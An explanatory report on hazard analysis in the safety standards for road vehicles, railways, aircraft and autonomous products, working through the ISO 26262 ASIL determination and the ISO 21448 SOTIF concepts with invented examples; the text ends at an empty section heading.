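# Hazard analysis in the safety standards for cars, trains, aircraft and autonomous products

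## What is a hazard analysis, and which standards require one?

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers usually begin it while the system is still a concept, and they record the possible causes and consequences of each danger. Safety standards require a hazard analysis for cars, trains, aircraft and, more recently, self-driving vehicles. This report covers five of these standards: ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for road vehicles, UL 4600 for autonomous products, EN 50126 for railways and ARP4761A for civil aircraft. They differ in vocabulary, in the dangers they cover and in legal weight, but they share a few ideas.

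### A train that moves when it should stand still

A train is standing at a platform with its doors open. It begins to roll, and a passenger who is stepping off falls and breaks a wrist. CENELEC's *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017), the part of the European railway standard that sets out safety methods, has almost this case as its example of a hazard, under the name "unintentional train motion". (CENELEC is the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization.)

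A hazard is a condition or state of a system that could lead to harm. Here the hazard is the unintended motion, the accident is the fall, and the harm is the broken wrist. CENELEC's *EN 50126-1:2017/A1:2024* (2024), an amendment to the first part of the railway standard, defines an accident as an unintended event or series of events that results in harm. The distinction between hazard and accident matters because one hazard can lead to several accidents, or to none. If the train moves in a station, people may fall. If it runs too fast on the open line, it may hit another train. If it rolls half a metre beside an empty platform, the hazard has occurred but no accident follows.

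A hazard can have many causes. A valve may leak, a driver may release the brake by mistake, or software may release it at the wrong moment. CENELEC draws the relationship between causes, hazards and accidents as a bow tie, with many causes on one side, a single hazard in the middle and many possible accidents on the other side.

Whether something counts as a cause or a hazard depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. CENELEC gives the example of a train that passes a red signal and enters another train's route. For the railway as a whole, this is the hazard, a collision is the accident, and a braking distance that is too long is the cause. But for the engineers who build the train, the long braking distance is the hazard, and its cause is a driver who braked late or not at all. Safety equipment that triggers the emergency brake acts as a barrier between the hazard and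 the collision. An analysis without a stated boundary is therefore hard to check, because readers can't tell which causes it should include.

The railway standard does not require a complete list of hazards either. CENELEC expects a "reasonable analysis", leaves what is reasonable to judgement, and accepts that the analysis will sometimes miss hazards beyond current knowledge.

Risk combines how severe the harm from a hazard would be with how likely it is. Risk assessment means estimating both and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the designers must add protection, and the standards use an integrity level to grade how much rigour that protection needs. Railways use the safety integrity level (SIL), cars use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and aviation uses the development assurance level (DAL). ISO 26262 derives the ASIL from severity, exposure and controllability.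 CENELEC permits a SIL only for electronic functions, so the circuit that commands a train's brake can have one. For non-electronic parts, such as the steel brake block, engineers follow established codes of practice instead.

Two documents, the hazard log and the safety case, bring this work together. The hazard log records every identified hazard, its treatment and its status. It has to be kept up to date because, as Shefa and Topcu (2025) point out in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, a safety assessment is accurate only for the version of the design that the engineers analysed, and later changes can make it obsolete. The safety case builds on the log. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application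 in a specified environment. For the train, the log would show that someone had found unintended motion and dealt with it, and the safety case would have to argue that the treatment is good enough. In some regimes an independent assessor then examines that argument.

### Failures, design errors and insufficiencies

The train can roll away for three quite different reasons, and the standards treat them differently.

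If a relay contact welds shut and the brake releases, that is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict which relay will fail or when, but engineers can estimate the failure rate of large numbers of identical relays. Adding a second relay reduces the risk.

Now suppose a programmer wrote software that releases the brake whenever the driver changes cabs while the doors are closing. That is a systematic design error, present in every train of the type from the first day, and every one of them will roll under the same conditions. A second computer running the same program gives no protection. Failure statistics are little help either, so the main defence is disciplined development, with reviews, tests and people who check each other's work.

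The remaining possibility is an insufficiency without failure, in which every part works as specified but the design was never good enough for the situation. For example, the train may be standing on an icy gradient with its wheels locked when it starts to slide. The wheel sensors correctly detect that the wheels are not turning, so the software, as specified, classifies the sliding train as stationary.

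Road vehicles have a separate standard for each kind of hazard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that contains the hazard analysis, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It includes systematic failures and random hardware failures, but not how well a system performs when it works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards from insufficiencies in a system's specification or performance, and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. A camera blinded by low sun is an example of such an insufficiency, comparable to the sliding train. The two scopes are less distinct than they appear, because a gap in a specification looks like a design error under ISO 26262 and an insufficiency under ISO 21448. A developer who applies only one of the standards could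 miss it.

### How the common methods work

The definitions describe what a hazard analysis should contain but give no procedure for finding it. Engineers have various methods for this, four of which come up very often.

HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team takes each element of the design and combines it with guide words such as "no", "less", "late" or "reverse". For the train's brake command, "late" means that the brake engages after the train has already rolled. The team then works out what could cause that and what would follow.

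FMEA, failure mode and effects analysis, goes from the bottom up. The analyst lists the parts or functions, asks how each could fail, and traces the effect first locally and then on the whole system. In the common version that Shefa and Topcu describe, the analyst scores each failure for severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D), and multiplies the scores into a risk priority number:

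RPN = S × O × D

Multiplying the scores is convenient but crude. A failure scored 10, 1 and 4 gets an RPN of 40, and so does one scored 2, 5 and 4, although the first may kill someone and the second may be only a nuisance.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from a single unwanted event, here "train rolls at platform", down through its possible causes. The analyst joins causes with AND where all must occur together and with OR where any one is enough. If the analyst knows the probabilities of the events at the bottom of the tree, they can calculate the probability of the unwanted event at the top.

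A small invented example shows both the use of this and the trap. Suppose the train rolls only if the service brake and the parking brake both fail to hold, and each fails at one stop in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If both brakes take their commands from one control unit, and that unit wrongly releases both at one stop in 10,000, then both brakes fail at about one stop in 9,900, roughly a hundred times more often than one in a million. CENELEC makes searching for such common causes one of the main tasks of a railway hazard analysis. It also has an annex on typical mistakes in quantification, such as confusing failure rates with probabilities.

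STPA, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the newest of the four. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it out of the view that many accidents come from inadequate control and not from broken parts. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure: which people and machines issue commands, to what, and what feedback they receive.
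3. Find the unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or holds it too long.
4. Work out the scenarios in which each unsafe control action could happen.

In the icy gradient example, an FMEA that examines the train part by part may find nothing, since no part fails. But an STPA finds that the controller does not apply an extra brake because its feedback reads zero speed.

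Shefa and Topcu make a related criticism of FMEA and of functional hazard analysis, a method that starts from a system's functions and asks what happens when each one goes wrong. They conclude that both methods depend on the analyst's subjective judgement and are poorly suited to failures that arise from unforeseen interactions. They reviewed the literature and did not test the methods with working analysts, so their argument is about what the methods can do in principle and provides little evidence of how much skilled people miss with them.

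Developers can often choose the method. The second part of EN 50126 offers several, but once a team selects one, it must follow that method's mandatory requirements for that system.

### The five standards and their editions

The aviation document is SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), which is 692 pages long. EUROCAE, the European organisation for civil aviation equipment, publishes its counterpart, ED-135. The table lists ARP4761A with the other four documents as they stand in December 2026.

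| Standard | Scope | Issuing body | Current edition | Name of the hazard analysis | Integrity scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds | ISO | Second edition, December 2018 | Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) | ASIL A to D |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies in road vehicles that depend on complex sensing and processing | ISO | First edition, June 2022 | Identification and evaluation of hazards | None of its own; acceptance criteria for the remaining risk |
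| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and other products operating without human supervision | UL Standards & Engagement | Third edition, March 2023 | Hazard identification and risk evaluation, as part of the safety case | None of its own |
| EN 50126-1 and -2 | Railway signalling, rolling stock and fixed installations | CENELEC | 2017, with amendments of November 2024 | Risk analysis for the railway; hazard analysis for the system under consideration | SIL 1 to 4, electronic functions only |
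| ARP4761A / ED-135 | Civil aircraft, their systems and equipment | SAE International and EUROCAE | December 2023 | Functional hazard assessment (FHA) | DAL A to E |

More than one row can apply to the same product. UL (2023) recommends that the safety case for a highly automated vehicle draw on ISO 26262, ISO 21448, UL 4600 and a separate standard for cybersecurity. UL sells training and assessments for these standards, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them. But the standards' scopes support the recommendation, because no single row covers broken parts, inadequate sensing and the absence of a driver.

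Some of these editions are being revised. ISO had a working draft of the next ISO 26262 in March 2026 and reached the same stage with the second edition of ISO 21448 in July. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the new ISO 26262 would not appear until 2027, which looks hard to meet for a text still in draft last spring. The railway amendments are already out, and CENELEC's *EN 50126-2:2017/A1:2024* (2024) gives national standards bodies until 30 November 2027 to withdraw any standards that conflict with the amended second part.

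### IEC 61508, the common ancestor

Several of these documents are based on IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. According to IEC (2026), its first purpose is to help technical committees write standards for their own sectors, and its second is to serve developers where no sector standard exists.

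Only some of these standards derive from IEC 61508. ISO 26262 adapts it directly for road vehicles. EN 50126 is part of its railway application, and a supplier that meets EN 50126 and the other suitable railway standards need not also demonstrate compliance with IEC 61508. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are related to it indirectly, since they cover what ISO 26262 leaves out. The aviation guidelines have a separate history. SAE first issued ARP4761 in 1996, before the IEC had published the first parts of IEC 61508.

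The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the third edition of Part 1, which contains the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, but the IEC has not yet published it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new text has more detailed competence requirements and adds requirements for the independence of people who carry out safety assurance. It also clarifies the scope regarding artificial intelligence, which it treats as a class of software technology.

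### What gives each standard its force

None of the five standards is a law, and what happens to a developer who ignores one depends on where its authority comes from.

UL 4600 is a voluntary consensus standard. Underwriters Laboratories convened an international panel of stakeholders, who proposed content, reviewed it and voted on it. Developers can choose whether to adopt the standard, unless a customer, insurer or regulator requires it.

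The two ISO standards are also voluntary, but carmakers commonly write ISO 26262 into their contracts with suppliers, who are then bound to follow it. National regulations may also refer to ISO standards, as ISO (2021) notes on the cover of its draft of ISO 21448. The wording of the regulation then determines how far the standard is binding.

EN 50126 has the strongest legal status, because European law cites it. The European Commission's *Décision d’exécution (UE) 2023/2584 de la Commission* (2023), an implementing decision last amended in April 2026, lists both parts of EN 50126 with their 2024 amendments as harmonised standards under the EU's directive on railway interoperability. This listing creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume a product that complies with the standard meets the essential legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may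 use another method, but must then prove that its product meets those requirements without the presumption. IEC 61508 does not create this presumption because it is not harmonised under any EU directive, according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025).

In aviation, the certification regulation is binding, and the manufacturer must satisfy a certifying authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. SAE International offers ARP4761A as guidelines a manufacturer may use to do this, and says other processes may be equally effective. A manufacturer may propose another process but must then persuade the authority that it works.

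## How does ISO 26262 turn a malfunction into a safety requirement?

ISO 26262 sets out its procedure for hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in clause 6 of Part 3, after a clause on how to describe the system. Engineers carry out the HARA early, often before they have settled on a design. They take a function of the car, consider what could happen on the road if the electronics malfunctioned, and assign each outcome an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The ASIL determines which of the standard's later requirements apply, so a judgement made in the first months of a project can affect years of work on hardware and software.

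In automatic emergency braking, a radar and a camera monitor the road ahead, and a controller applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Suppose the controller brakes hard on a motorway with nothing in front of the car. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are those of Part 3.

### Describing the item

ISO 26262 calls the thing under analysis an "item", which is a system or combination of systems that provides a function at the level of the whole vehicle. The item definition in clause 5 describes what the item does, in which operating modes, its boundary and what it exchanges with systems outside it. It also records legal requirements and any hazards the developers already know from similar products.

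For the emergency brake, the team might draw the boundary around the radar, the camera and the controller, and treat the hydraulic brakes as a separate item. That is reasonable, but adaptive cruise control and stability control also send commands to those brakes, and the commands can conflict. Someone has to analyse these conflicts, and nobody will if each team assumes they belong to another team's item.

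### No credit for built-in protection

Clause 6 begins by requiring the team to analyse the item as if it had no safety mechanisms of its own. For example, the controller might compare the radar with the camera and cancel any braking request that only one of them supports. The team must ignore this check in the HARA, even if last year's model already had it.

The reason is that the ASIL has to determine how good the check must be. If the team counted on the check in advance, unintended braking would look unlikely or mild and the ASIL would come out low. The engineers would then develop the check with little rigour, and the low rating would depend on a mechanism that nobody had good reason to trust. Similarly, if software switches the function off above, say, 80 km/h, the team still can't exclude motorways from the analysis, because the fault may be in that software.

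The team may, however, take account of protection outside the item if that protection is sufficiently independent of the item, as a roadside crash barrier is.

### From malfunctions to hazardous events

Next the team lists the situations in which a malfunction could hurt someone, including correct use of the car and misuse the developers can reasonably foresee. Then it looks for the hazards.

The standard does not endorse a method for this. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), one of the fullest public accounts of the procedure, used HAZOP together with the first step of STPA. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe center carried out the study for the road safety regulator NHTSA. The HAZOP combined each function with seven guide words: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent,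 incorrect direction, not requested, and locked.

For the function "apply the brakes", "not requested" means the car brakes when it shouldn't, as in the motorway case. "Locked" means the brakes stay on after the danger has passed, and "loss of function" means the car fails to brake before a real obstacle. The team describes each hazard as something the whole vehicle does, here "unintended hard braking", and analyses the causes later.

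The team rates hazardous events, which are hazards combined with situations. Unintended hard braking at walking pace in a car park and the same braking on a motorway are different hazardous events.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

The team gives every hazardous event three classes. The table follows the wording of the standard as Brewer and colleagues reproduce it.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
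|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

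Severity is the extent of the harm if the accident happens. The table describes the severity classes loosely, so an annex offers a way to tie them to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (the worst). According to Brewer and colleagues, an event is S3 if the chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury is above 10%. It is S2 if it falls short of S3 but the chance of an injury of grade 3 or higher is above 10%, and S1 if it falls short of S2 but the chance of any injury is above 10%.

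Exposure is the probability that the car is in a situation where the fault could do harm. The team assumes that the fault happens, so the probability of the fault itself plays no part in the HARA. As a guide, the annex puts situations that take up more than 10% of operating time in E4, those that take up 1% to 10% in E3, and those below 1% in E2. E1 is for situations that most drivers hardly ever meet.

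Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. These people include the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle, such as a pedestrian who can jump aside. The annex suggests C1 if at least 99% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

Risk depends on how often the fault occurs, how often it coincides with a dangerous situation, how often people fail to escape and how badly they are hurt. The team estimates only the last three because the ASIL derived from them sets how rare the fault has to be and how carefully the developers must guard against it.

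### The ASIL table

The standard converts the classes into an ASIL with a table:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
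| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM (quality management) means the manufacturer's ordinary quality process is enough and ISO 26262 adds no safety requirements for that event. Above QM, the grades run from ASIL A, the least strict, to ASIL D, the strictest.

Nobody needs to memorise the table, because it reduces to a sum. Add the three class numbers:

S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM.

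This rule holds for all 36 cells, of which only one is ASIL D and 18 are QM. The rule fails if any class is zero. An event rated S0, E4 and C3 adds up to 7, but it needs no ASIL because nobody gets hurt.

Adding class numbers has a better basis than the risk priority number in FMEA. Each step of exposure stands for roughly ten times as much time in the situation, and each step of controllability for roughly ten times as many people who fail to escape. Adding these classes is like adding logarithms, so the sum behaves somewhat like a product of probabilities. Severity has no such scale, and treating one step of injury as equivalent to one step of exposure is a convention.

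### Rating the motorway case

The car is travelling at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, with another car 30 metres behind it. The emergency brake triggers at full force, slowing the car at about 9 metres per second squared.

Controllability here depends on the driver behind. If both cars brake equally hard, the following driver must react within 0.9 seconds to avoid a collision, because that is how long it takes to cover the 30 metres between them at this speed. Few drivers react to an unexpected emergency that fast. One who needs 1.5 seconds hits the car in front at a closing speed of about 49 km/h. The driver of the braking car can't do much in so short a time either, so the team chooses C3.

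If traffic data show that cars of this type spend 16% of their operating time on motorways with another vehicle this close behind, the exposure class is E4.

Severity is harder to rate. The team chooses S3 because it decides that the chance of critical injuries is above 10%. Most people would survive a collision between two modern cars at 49 km/h, which points to S2, but the vehicle behind could be a motorcycle, and on a busy motorway a third and fourth vehicle may run into the wreck at higher speed.

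3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the event gets ASIL D.

A second team might have looked only at the first collision and chosen S2, which gives a total of 9 and ASIL C. Both teams would have applied the table correctly. Nearly all the judgement goes into choosing the classes, and the rest is arithmetic.

### Safety goals and verification

For every hazardous event with an ASIL, the team writes a safety goal, the top-level safety requirement for the item. In this case it could read: "The system shall prevent hard braking unless the driver requests it or a collision is imminent." The goal describes what the vehicle must achieve and leaves the technical solution open. It inherits the ASIL of its event, or the highest ASIL if it covers several events.

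The next clause of Part 3 breaks the safety goal down into functional safety requirements, and engineers may now include protective measures. One requirement could make the controller compare two independent sensors before it brakes hard. Another could limit how long a false command lasts. If the controller releases the brakes after 0.3 seconds, the car has lost a little under 10 km/h, and the driver behind has a much better chance of avoiding a collision.

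"Loss of function" gets its own rating and its own goal, and the two goals conflict. Requiring more evidence before the controller brakes reduces unnecessary braking but delays the response to a real obstacle. The HARA does not resolve this trade-off, but the ASILs show which error the developers must guard against more rigorously.

Finally, somebody verifies the analysis by checking that the team chose sensible situations and covered the hazardous events completely, that the results fit the item definition, and that each safety goal has the right ASIL. They also compare the HARA with those of related items. If the brake team rated unintended hard braking as D and the cruise control team rated it as B, the teams should be able to justify the difference. ISO 26262 also requires a separate review by people independent of those who wrote the analysis. In 2018, ISO added a subclause for trucks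 and buses on variation between vehicles, since the same chassis may become a tanker or a refuse lorry.

### What one step costs

Changing any of the three classes by one step changes the ASIL by one grade, as long as the sum stays between 7 and 10. In the braking example, rating severity as S2 instead of S3 lowers the ASIL from D to C. If the team also argues for an exposure rating of E3, the ASIL drops to B.

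A safety goal's ASIL affects how strict the later hardware and software work must be. For a goal at ASIL D, Part 5 of the 2018 edition sets a target of fewer than one violation from random hardware failures in 100 million hours of operation. The target at C is ten times looser. At D, safety mechanisms must also cover enough faults that at most 1% of the hardware's failure rate comes from single faults that can directly violate the goal. The limit is 3% at C and 10% at B. These hardware targets are only recommendations at B. For software, the standard strongly recommends at D, and less strongly at C, that testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

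A lower ASIL saves money, which gives a team under pressure a reason to underrate a hazard. Overrating is also a problem, because an unnecessary ASIL D may make a useful safety function too expensive to offer on a cheap car.

The standard allows engineers to reduce the burden after the HARA through decomposition. For instance, they can divide a requirement at D between two redundant elements and develop each to B, if the two are sufficiently independent. The safety goal stays at D. If both elements depend on the same power supply or program, they are not independent enough, as with the two train brakes that shared a control unit.

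### Slicing the situation

A team can lower the exposure rating by dividing a situation into narrower ones, even if everyone agrees on the facts. The 16% of operating time in the example covers day and night, wet and dry roads, bends and straights. If the team divides it into eight equally common situations, such as "close traffic behind, at night, on a wet straight", each takes up 2% of operating time, which is E3, and the sum falls to 9. With 32 equally common situations, each takes up 0.5%, which is E2, and the sum falls to 8.

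| Situations in the list | Share of time in each | Exposure | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | E4 | D |
| 8 | 2% | E3 | C |
| 32 | 0.5% | E2 | B |

The car is as dangerous as before, but the rating has dropped because the procedure takes the worst single situation and never adds the situations up again. A team could split situations this way in good faith, since details such as a wet road, which affects braking, make severity and controllability easier to judge.

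ISO 26262 requires the team to make sure that the level of detail in its list of situations does not lower the ASIL inappropriately, and it advises combining similar situations. This helps prevent crude splitting, but the standard sets no maximum number of situations, and what counts as "inappropriately" is again a matter of judgement. A reviewer can check for splitting by merging the situations that have the same severity and controllability, adding their shares of operating time, and seeing whether the ASIL rises. In the example, it returns to D.

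### How public studies applied the procedure

Carmakers rarely publish their HARAs, so the Volpe center's studies are valuable. Brewer and colleagues brought together analyses of four generic systems: automated lane centering, electric power steering, steer-by-wire (where no mechanical link connects the steering wheel to the wheels in normal operation) and conventional hydraulic brakes. They used the first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011, in which the HARA was clause 7.

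The analysts rated 14 situations for steer-by-wire, 26 for electric power steering, 48 for lane centering and 201 for the hydraulic brakes. Some variables, such as vehicle speed, were common to all the systems, while others, such as braking force, applied to only one. The level of detail can thus differ widely within one research programme, though the 201 situations were not necessarily divided too finely. For each hazard, the analysts kept the highest ASIL across all the situations.

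Their STPA was equally thorough. For each command a controller can issue, the analysts listed the surrounding conditions, such as whether the driver is attentive, and applied six guide words to every combination. This produced far too many rows to read comfortably, so they merged the redundant ones with an algorithm from circuit design.

Two further Volpe studies show that a few safety goals can lead to many requirements. Van Eikema Hommes, Becker and Najm (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, set five safety goals for the electronic throttle of a diesel car and derived 204 safety requirements. Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, set seven goals for electric vehicles and derived 202 requirements. Both studies averaged dozens of requirements per goal, so an error in one goal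 or its ASIL affects many requirements. Both also used their results to identify possible improvements to the standard's risk assessment.

These studies were demonstrations on generic systems. Because the analysts had no particular design to assess, they left out the FMEA steps that estimate how often a failure occurs and how likely the design is to detect it. The studies show that outsiders can follow the procedure from start to finish, but they are not evidence that a second team would have chosen the same classes.

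### Controllability without a driver

Controllability depends on someone being able to react. An attentive driver usually can, but some driverless vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on how to rate controllability at Levels 4 and 5, the two highest levels of automation. The vehicle does all the driving at both levels, under certain conditions at Level 4 and everywhere at Level 5.

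They assigned C3 throughout. They did not assume that another onboard system would step in, because no regulation requires one. This choice is cautious and keeps the table usable. With C fixed at 3, nine of the twelve combinations of severity and exposure receive an ASIL, compared with half the cells in the full table.

A blanket C3 rating loses information, because people outside the vehicle can still react, and the standard's definition of controllability includes them. If a driverless car slows gently by mistake, most drivers behind will cope, yet the event gets the same rating as a sudden swerve. In the motorway example, having no driver in the car changes nothing, because controllability already depended on the driver behind. A better approach might be to ask, for each hazardous event, who can still prevent the harm, and to use C3 when nobody can.

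Partly automated cars pose a harder problem. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. Brewer and colleagues cite human factors research that casts doubt on whether drivers can always do this. They therefore rated lane centering at this level twice, once with an engaged driver and once with a driver who has stopped paying attention, which they treated as foreseeable misuse. An event with S3 and E4 is ASIL B if the driver can easily correct it (C1) but ASIL D if the driver can't (C3). I think the second rating is the better one to design for, since a system that steers well for hours can lead drivers to stop paying attention.

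A high ASIL alone does not determine what a driverless car should do after a fault. If a driver is present, the system can often switch itself off and sound a warning, but a driverless system may have to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working long enough to stop the car somewhere safe. The steering and brakes must then meet this requirement too, because a lane-keeping computer that survives a fault is of little use if the steering motor fails.

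### The third edition

The current HARA dates from 2018, and its successor has reached a formal vote. A twelve-week ballot on the draft international standard began on 14 October 2026 for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), on hardware, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026), which contains guidelines. The ballot on ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), on supporting processes such as confidence in software tools, began the same day. Public comment on Parts 7, 8 and 9 also opened that day, according to *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, a committee page of BSI, the British standards body.

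*Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists Part 3 under the new title "Product development at the item level", which will replace "Concept phase". BSI is accepting comments on the draft under that title until 7 December 2026.

None of these listings mentions a change to the HARA. Part 3's new title suggests that it may grow beyond the concept phase, but gives no information about the classes or the ASIL table. Parts 5, 8 and 10 keep the 2018 edition's limits on scope, so the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 seems likely to remain.

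That leaves the committee with some known difficulties. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a slide deck from a British engineering consultancy, raises the question of how to manage overlaps and conflicts with the standards for SOTIF and cybersecurity. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from a training and consulting firm, lists gaps that the committee still has to address, including the handover between car and driver and measures of whether a set of scenarios is complete.

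The publication date is uncertain. Omnex expected the draft international standard in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028, but the ballots began about a year ahead of that schedule and close in early January 2027. Publication later that year is possible if the votes go smoothly, but 2028 is more likely if the comments require another round of drafting.

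## What does ISO 21448 require when nothing has broken?

A car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The radar, camera, controller and brakes all work as specified. ISO 21448 gives almost this case as an example (ISO, 2022). ISO 26262 does not cover it, because that standard assumes the intended function is safe.

The driver behind faces the same hazard as in the HARA example, unintended hard braking. ISO 21448 covers such cases under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies.

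### From insufficiency to harm

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in what the developers specified or in what the technology can do. With an insufficiency of specification, the car follows its specification, but the specification is wrong or incomplete. For example, it may set too short a following distance for the cruise control. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range or a classifier that confuses signs with cars.

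An insufficiency can stay harmless for years until a triggering condition activates it. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an automated car following a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car can barely see the truck's load, which is a performance insufficiency, so it doesn't increase its distance. If the ice falls, the car performs an evasive manoeuvre that its designers specified badly. Failing to increase the distance counts as hazardous behaviour too, although the car has done nothing unusual.

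For the road sign, the causal chain looks like this:

1. The car approaches a sign that looks like the back of a vehicle to its sensors (the triggering condition).
2. This activates the classifier's performance insufficiency, and the classifier reports a vehicle that isn't there. ISO calls such a wrong result an output insufficiency.
3. The car brakes hard for no reason (the hazardous behaviour, which creates the hazard).
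4. Another car is following closely, so the hazard can lead to harm (the hazardous event).
5. The driver behind can't react in time, and people get hurt.

If the controller brakes only when radar and camera agree, the classifier's mistake makes the car brake wrongly only if the same scenario also activates an insufficiency in the radar. This could happen if the sign is metal and reflects strongly.

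Drivers can contribute to harm in two ways. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a city may cause hazardous behaviour, for instance because the function does not respond to stop signs. ISO calls this direct misuse and treats it as a possible triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car does not cause its mistake but can no longer correct it, which is indirect misuse. The standard covers both kinds of misuse if developers can reasonably foresee them, but it excludes deliberate tampering.

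### Clause 6: hazards and acceptable risk

Clause 6 starts at the level of the whole vehicle, as the HARA does. Analysts work out what the function could do wrong and what could follow. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard's own example of unintended braking, which can cause a rear-end collision or make people inside the vehicle fall. Analysts must also look beyond the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the developers specified the function, such as certain roads, speeds and weather.

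The team uses severity and controllability mainly to decide which hazardous behaviours to drop from the analysis. It drops a behaviour only if every hazard it could cause is either harmless or controllable in general. Unintended braking can cause a hazard that is neither, so it stays in the analysis.

Under ISO 21448, the team sets an acceptance criterion for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures. It also sets one or more validation targets, the test results it will use to argue that the car meets the criterion. For example, "at most one unintended braking in so many kilometres" is an acceptance criterion, and "no unintended braking during a test drive of so many kilometres" is a validation target. The acceptance criterion determines how much evidence engineers need about the finished car's behaviour. ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the ASIL, which governs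 development.

A low ASIL therefore gives no exemption. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends setting acceptance criteria and validation targets for every SOTIF hazard, including those rated QM. It also describes dividing the overall criterion into targets for each class of scenario, so developers know where to test.

The standard doesn't prescribe a number for the acceptance criterion, but it lists principles for choosing one:

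- ALARP: reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
- GAMAB: be at least as safe as a comparable existing system.
- MEM: compare the added risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population.
- Positive risk balance: prevent more harm than the function causes.

A criterion can also be qualitative. ISO gives the example of a lane-keeping system that steers when it shouldn't. The developers could limit its effect on the car to that of a gust of side wind, which drivers can demonstrably handle.

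### Clause 7: two ways to search for causes

Clause 7 requires developers to identify the insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind each hazardous behaviour. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) describes two parallel ways to find them.

Analysts can look for hazardous situations in two ways. One is to start from the known limits of the components. If the camera can't see lane markings that have little contrast with the road, they look for situations where contrast is low, such as a change from asphalt to concrete. The other is to start from the environment and foreseeable misuse, such as crosswind, a swerving lorry or an inattentive driver, and ask how the system would respond. The first may miss situations that aren't in any data sheet, while the second produces an almost endless list, so it makes sense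 to use both.

It is unclear how detailed the list should be. Becker and colleagues found both very general examples in the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448, such as "special road conditions" that produce misleading radar echoes, and very specific ones, such as heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors. A general entry may cover many different problems without identifying them, but a list of specific ones will never be complete.

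The team then judges whether the car's response to each triggering condition is acceptable. If it isn't, the remedies in clause 8 are to improve the system, restrict its use, hand control to the driver or make misuse harder. After any change, the team returns to the specification in clause 5, because a new sensor, for example, has its own limits.

### The four scenario areas

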